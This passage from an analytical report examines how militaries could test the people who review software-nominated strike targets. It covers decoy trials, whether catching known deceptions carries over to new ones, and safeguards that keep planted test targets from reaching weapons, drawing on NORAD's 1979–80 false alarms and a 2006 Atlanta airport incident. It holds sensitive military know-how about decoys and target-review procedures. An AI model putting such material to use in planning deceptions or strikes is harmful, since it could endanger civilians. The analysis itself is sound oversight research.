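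Such a trial has three advantages over a planted picture. Every sensor records the same object, so a reviewer who checks the radar image finds what a real decoy would show there. The trial also tests the whole chain, so a hidden vehicle that the software never nominates counts as a miss even though no reviewer saw it. And the team can invent tricks instead of choosing from a list. The Jeep experiment shows why real objects matter, because patches that worked on a computer mostly failed outdoors, though it tested only software and had no reviewers.

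The cost limits how many decoys a trial can include, and so how much it can show. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 decoys, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. By the formula used earlier for covert tests, distinguishing a 66% catch rate from a 90% one takes about 43 decoys and 43 library items. A military could manage that over a year or two for a whole team, though perhaps not for each reviewer.

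Location is a harder problem. A decoy on a home training range has home coordinates, so a reviewer who reads them will know what it is. Changing the coordinates makes the record artificial again, and a reviewer who compares the landscape with a map would find the mismatch. Trials during exercises abroad, or on ranges that resemble the likely theatre of war, would reduce the problem. The team is also limited by its imagination, because its members know their own side's methods better than the enemy's. Captured decoys would help.

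### Does skill carry over to new deceptions?

Physical trials could show how well reviewers catch a particular new deception. To rely on ordinary test scores between trials, a military would also have to know that reviewers who are good at catching known deceptions are good at catching unknown ones.

The closest evidence comes from baggage images. McCarley, Kramer and colleagues (2004), in *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, had people search simulated X-ray images for knives over five sessions. They became faster and more accurate, and their eye movements showed that the gain came entirely from recognising knives once they looked at them, not from scanning the bags more effectively. Performance dropped with unfamiliar knives, so part of the skill was specific to the knives they had practised on. If practice doesn't fully carry over from one knife to another, a reviewer who has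 learned to recognise a wooden launcher may be little better at spotting an inflatable one. The water-bottle experiment described earlier suggests the same.

Neither experiment involved a machine's nominations or an opponent who adapts, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor van Lier and colleagues showed their altered pictures to reviewers. A direct experiment would hold back whole types of deception from practice, not just individual pictures. Half of the reviewers would practise on, say, decoys and outdated records for some months, with feedback, while the other half spent the same time on ordinary nominations. Both groups would then review sound nominations mixed with a type of deception that neither had seen, such as harmless objects painted to mislead the software.

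If the trained group caught more of the new type without rejecting more sound nominations, the practice had carried over to the new type. If it rejected more of everything, it had only become more suspicious, which might still be useful but isn't skill at spotting deception. Detecting an improvement from 30% to 50% would take about 90 showings of the new type in each group, or six for each of 15 reviewers. The experimenters would need to repeat this with several held-back types, because any one of them might be easy.

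The same data could also show whether the reviewers with the best scores on known deceptions catch the most new ones, which matters more for judging individuals. This is separate from whether training works, because training could help everybody equally even if scores didn't predict who catches new deceptions, and scores could predict that even if training did nothing. The covert tests that Buser and colleagues analysed support a link of this kind for airport screeners, but those tests weren't designed to use new kinds of threat.

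Habits of checking may carry over to new kinds of deception better than skill at spotting familiar tricks. Checking a picture's date, opening the radar image or asking why the software chose an object works the same way whatever the trick is. The experimenters could log these steps for every nomination and test whether they predict catches on the new types of deception better than the ordinary score does.

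## How can test targets be inserted without risking a real strike?

A target reviewer who misses a planted false nomination approves an attack. Unless something stops that approval, it reaches the people who assign weapons, and its coordinates may belong to a real building. Baggage screening doesn't have this risk, because when a screener misses a fictional bomb, the software removes the image and a harmless bag goes on to the aircraft.

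Even at airports, the step that reveals the test can fail. In April 2006, according to AviationPros' *Glitch caused Atlanta airport shutdown*, a screener at Hartsfield-Jackson airport saw what looked like an explosive and pressed the button, but the system didn't tell her it was a test. Schneier's *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation* (2006) reports that staff searched the bags on the belt by hand and found nothing, because the bomb was only a picture. The airport closed its checkpoints for about two hours. The Associated Press's *Security scare disrupts planes* (2006) reports that the closure affected at least 120 flights and that officials reopened the checkpoints without knowing for certain whether there had been a threat.

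The Atlanta screener had passed the test, so the fault only caused a delay. In target review, the same fault would matter most when the reviewer failed the test, because the wrongly approved target would then move toward a strike with nothing to show that it was fictional.

### The simulated attack of 9 November 1979

The best-documented case of test data entering a live military system comes from NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that warns of missile attacks. On 9 November 1979, its screens showed a test scenario of a mass Soviet attack as if it were real. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), staff were testing NORAD's new computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the regular warning display. Early press reports had mistakenly blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. Smith writes in *Test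 Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality* that testers meant to run the scenario on an off-line backup but ran it on the operational system. Hartinger (1980), then NORAD's commander, reported after a four-month investigation that nobody could reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the false alarm to President Carter in a memo that accompanies *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and the system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's staff couldn't tell at once that it was false, so they began the alert procedures for a mass raid. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the nuclear bomber force noticed that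 something was wrong, because they also received data straight from the radars and satellites, which were working normally and showed no missiles.

Brown wrote that officials identified the alarm as false in less than six minutes. *November 9, 1979*, a short Air Force history note, reports that eight minutes passed between the appearance of the test data and NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. By then, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not on board. Brown said that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert.

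People caught the error because some of their evidence did not come through the faulty display. Target reviewers may not have such independent evidence. Before the Minab strike, the target list, the old pictures and probably the no-strike list agreed with one another and were wrong.

Brown told Carter that NORAD had made a recurrence impossible by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. Four months later, test data entered the warning system as real data twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both. On 5 March, the computer at a new radar site treated a simulated target as real. On 6 March, a switch in the wrong position at a ground station in Australia let test data through.

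Nobody was fooled for long on 6 March because the test team had given all users 72 hours' notice, switched on warning lights and kept a voice line open. NORAD could tell everyone because it was testing equipment. People testing a target reviewer can't tell the reviewer when a test is coming, but they can tell everyone who would act on the reviewer's decision.

NORAD eventually separated its tests from its operations altogether. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that NORAD built a $16 million test centre away from the command post, with computers that did the same job as the live ones.

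### Three places to insert a test target

A military could follow NORAD's example and test its reviewers away from operations, or it could put the test items closer to real work. The comparison below is inferred from the airport, hospital and missile-warning cases.

| Place | Realism | Risk of a real strike | Chance of recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed queue on separate computers | Genuine old cases, but reviewers know that no lives depend on them | Very low if nothing connects the computers to live systems | Reviewers know that the session is a test, but not which cases are false |
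| Parallel copy of the live queue | Today's cases at today's pace | Low, unless someone connects the copy by mistake or acts on a decision made in it | Moderate, since reviewers may notice that their approvals lead to nothing |
| Live queue | Full | Highest, and dependent on the safeguards | Lowest if the items are well made |

A replayed queue lets the military test anything, including a flood of decoys that would paralyse a live queue. But people may do better when they know they are being tested than they do at work, as the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study did, so a commander should expect replay scores to be too high.

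In a parallel copy of the review, one group of reviewers makes the real decisions while another judges the same nominations with test items mixed in. The second group's approvals never lead to a strike. This doubles the reviewing work, but it also reveals real nominations that one group approves and the other rejects, which should be reviewed again. The second group needs a quick way to reach the first, so that someone who recognises a school among the real nominations can get the strike stopped.

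Inserting test items into the live queue gives the most realistic test, but the items that are hardest to recognise as tests, real places with real records, are also the most dangerous if an approval leads to a real strike. A strike on a fictional launcher in an empty valley would waste a missile, while a strike on a real school would kill the people in it. Test items like the Minab record should therefore be used in a replay or a parallel copy of the queue. The live queue should contain only test items with harmless coordinates, though reviewers will probably recognise more of those as tests.

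The risk also depends on the stage of review. An analyst's approval normally passes through other people before anyone fires, so there is time to intercept it. The final approver's decision may go straight to a weapon crew. That person also sees too few nominations for live insertions to produce a meaningful score, so a replay would be safer and more informative.

### Safeguards for the live queue

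A hidden mark, disclosure, removal from shared maps and a log, taking effect in that order, could keep a test item in the live queue from reaching a weapon.

Each test item would carry a mark hidden from the reviewer, and every downstream system would reject items with that mark. However, a test item that lost its mark would look real. A safer design would have a separate program issue a pass to each real nomination, and the weapon-planning software would accept nothing without one. If a fault erased a test item's data, the software would still reject the item. The same fault could also block a real target, so commanders would want a manual override, and they would have to check the log before using it.

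Test messages should not share the format of real ones, as NORAD learned in June 1980. To check its lines, it constantly sent the other command posts blank attack warnings, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June, a faulty chip began to write other numbers into those spaces, and bomber crews started their engines. Three days later, NORAD found the fault by running the system in the same configuration, but the crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to a message that reports only the state of the line, according to Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators. A test nomination could likewise look normal on the reviewer's screen while the data behind it lacks the fields that a weapon needs.

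As soon as the reviewer decides on a test target, the software should hold the decision at the reviewer's workstation, show a message that the target was a test, and wait for the reviewer to confirm the message. If the message fails to appear, the decision should stay at the workstation. Atlanta's system had no such fallback, and the people around the screener had to treat the picture as a bomb.

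Instead of approving or rejecting a test target, a reviewer may ask for a new picture. If that request leaves the workstation, a drone may abandon a real task to photograph a launcher that doesn't exist. The software should answer such requests from a stored file, as an earlier section suggested, and reveal the test before any request reaches someone outside the test. A phone call to another unit is harder to intercept, so that unit needs a number it can call to check whether a target is a test.

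The third safeguard is to show the test item only in the reviewer's own view and keep it off shared maps. A false missile launcher on a shared map could lead a convoy to change its route or an artillery unit to open fire on its own authority. If the test requires a shared view, the software has to record everyone who opens the item and withdraw it from all of them, but it can't withdraw a screenshot or what one officer has told another over the radio.

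Finally, the log lists each item, the time it appeared, who saw it, what they decided, when the software disclosed it and when it left every display. At the end of a shift, the number of items closed must equal the number inserted. If six were inserted and only five were closed, staff should hold all approvals from that shift until they find the sixth. A log that staff could check within a minute might also have prevented most of the two-hour disruption in Atlanta, because they needed to know only whether the software had inserted a bomb image at that machine at that time.

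Safeguards protect far better when they fail independently, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 50 reviewers each see six false test items in each of 300 shifts a year and approve 20% of them. That makes 90,000 items and 18,000 wrong approvals. If the hidden mark fails once in 10,000 times, about two approvals a year get past it. Adding a second check that fails once in 1,000 times would reduce this to less than one every 500 years, but only if the two fail independently. If one software update disables both, about two a year would get through again. The mark, the disclosure message and the log should therefore run on different programs, ideally maintained by different teams.

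An enemy who could forge the mark could also attach it to their own real launchers, so that the weapon-planning software would not plan attacks on them. Comparing the marked items in the system with the log would expose this, because there would be more marked items than logged insertions.

### When a real error looks like a test

Even if no test item ever escapes, reviewers who know about the tests may treat real cases differently. Suppose a reviewer sees 200 nominations in a shift, of which 3%, or six, are false test items. The chance that a false nomination is a test depends on how many of the other 194 are false too:

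| Share of real nominations that are false | Real false nominations per shift | Chance that a false nomination is a test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | 24% |
| 3.5% | 7 | 47% |
| 1% | 2 | 76% |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 97% |

The better the machine and the earlier reviewers do their work, the more reasonable it is for a reviewer who sees a bad nomination to think "this must be a test". That reviewer may still reject the nomination, but is less likely to report that the record behind it is wrong. Reviewers could also become careless about approving, assuming that the system will catch any approval that matters. To guard against both problems, reviewers should have to write down what is wrong with a nomination before any message appears, and the instructions should tell them to treat every case as real until a message identifies it as a test.

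Hart and Goldwater raised a similar worry about missile warning. In the incidents of June 1980, officers at the command posts recognised the false data within minutes. But Hart and Goldwater noticed some confusion afterwards and asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack that followed stray data. False indications were already routine. In 1979, NORAD convened 1,544 conferences over sensor readings and changes that proved unthreatening or had an ordinary explanation, and another 78 over possible threats. According to the National Security Archive, Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote after the November alarm that officials' complacency about such events disturbed him.

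Screeners may take a "no test present" message to mean that a bag is safe, but airport staff still have to search or swab it. An armed force would need an equivalent rule. If a reviewer rejects a nomination and learns that it was real, the nomination should go to a second person with the reviewer's reasons attached, and nobody should be able to return it to the queue with a click.

### Who holds the key, and what a bad score leads to

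The reviewers' supervisor is a poor choice to hold the answer key (the list of test items and their correct answers), because high scores make the unit look good and give the supervisor a reason to drop hints. The company that makes the targeting software also has an interest in high scores, since low ones could point to a bad display. The Houston crime laboratory gave the job to a quality division separate from its analysts, and a military could give it to a small test office outside the chain that approves targets.

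A test target must be revealed as soon as it could lead to a real strike. Someone from the test office with the power to halt tests must be on duty whenever they are running, and the officer who releases weapons must be able to reach that person at once. A second person should check each item, including its coordinates, before it is inserted. The office should also be able to suspend insertions during an emergency.

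Punishing reviewers for mistakes would undo much of this work. When a company penalised its Italian guards for low scores, they began pressing the button for nearly every bag. Target reviewers under the same pressure would reject nearly everything, including real launchers. If the military punished wrong rejections instead, reviewers would approve more. Punishment would also encourage reviewers to share what they knew about the test items and discourage them from admitting that they had nearly approved a school. Extra training or a conversation about a missed item is less likely to have these effects.

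Punishing individuals is also hard to justify statistically, because it takes a long time to collect enough test results on each person. At six test items a shift, a reviewer needs about 17 shifts to see 100 items, the airport study's minimum for rough sorting, and about 36 to see the 214 that gave a reliability of 0.8. Half of the test items should be sound nominations, to measure wrong rejections, and this doubles the time needed to measure the catch rate. A commander who decides on five targets a day would need almost two years to see 100 test items, and by then the enemy, the software and the commander's skill may have changed.

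A team's catch rate can be measured much sooner than an individual's. Ten reviewers together see 60 test items in a shift and 300 in a five-day week. At a catch rate of 80%, the weekly figure is accurate to within about 4.5 percentage points, which is enough to show that a new display or software update has lowered the rate. The team's score is also often more useful than individual scores, because many errors come from records and displays that the whole team shares.

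But a team score can hide a dangerously weak reviewer. Nine reviewers who catch 85% and one who catches 35% average 80%. After a week in which each reviewer saw 30 test items, the weak one would have caught about 10 and the others about 25 each. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. So an armed force could report scores by team and examine an individual's score only when it is far below the others, without trying to rank the other nine.

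### What the law and military policy require

The main legal rule on checking targets is Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that its objectives are not civilian, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that they are. Under Article 52, attackers in doubt must presume that a school or a house is not in military use. The United States has signed but not ratified the protocol, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

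None of these rules mentions testing reviewers with planted cases. An armed force could argue that tests help it meet the duty to verify, because without them it doesn't know how well its verification works. But Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians in military operations. Putting a real school's coordinates in a live queue would be hard to reconcile with that when a replay could test the same skill. Tests also take time away from verifying real targets, about 22 minutes for six test items if a 12-hour shift covers 200 nominations.

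American policy deals more with weapons than with the people who review targets. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, updated in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt. The directive arguably doesn't cover software that only recommends targets, because such software isn't a weapon. It also doesn't set a catch rate that reviewers must reach.

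American doctrine also leaves target vetting optional, as the Minab case showed. Reviewers' scores provide no information about a check that a command has decided to skip. To find out whether staff carry out the checks, someone would have to follow a test item through the whole process. A parallel copy of the queue, with no weapon connected to it, would allow this.
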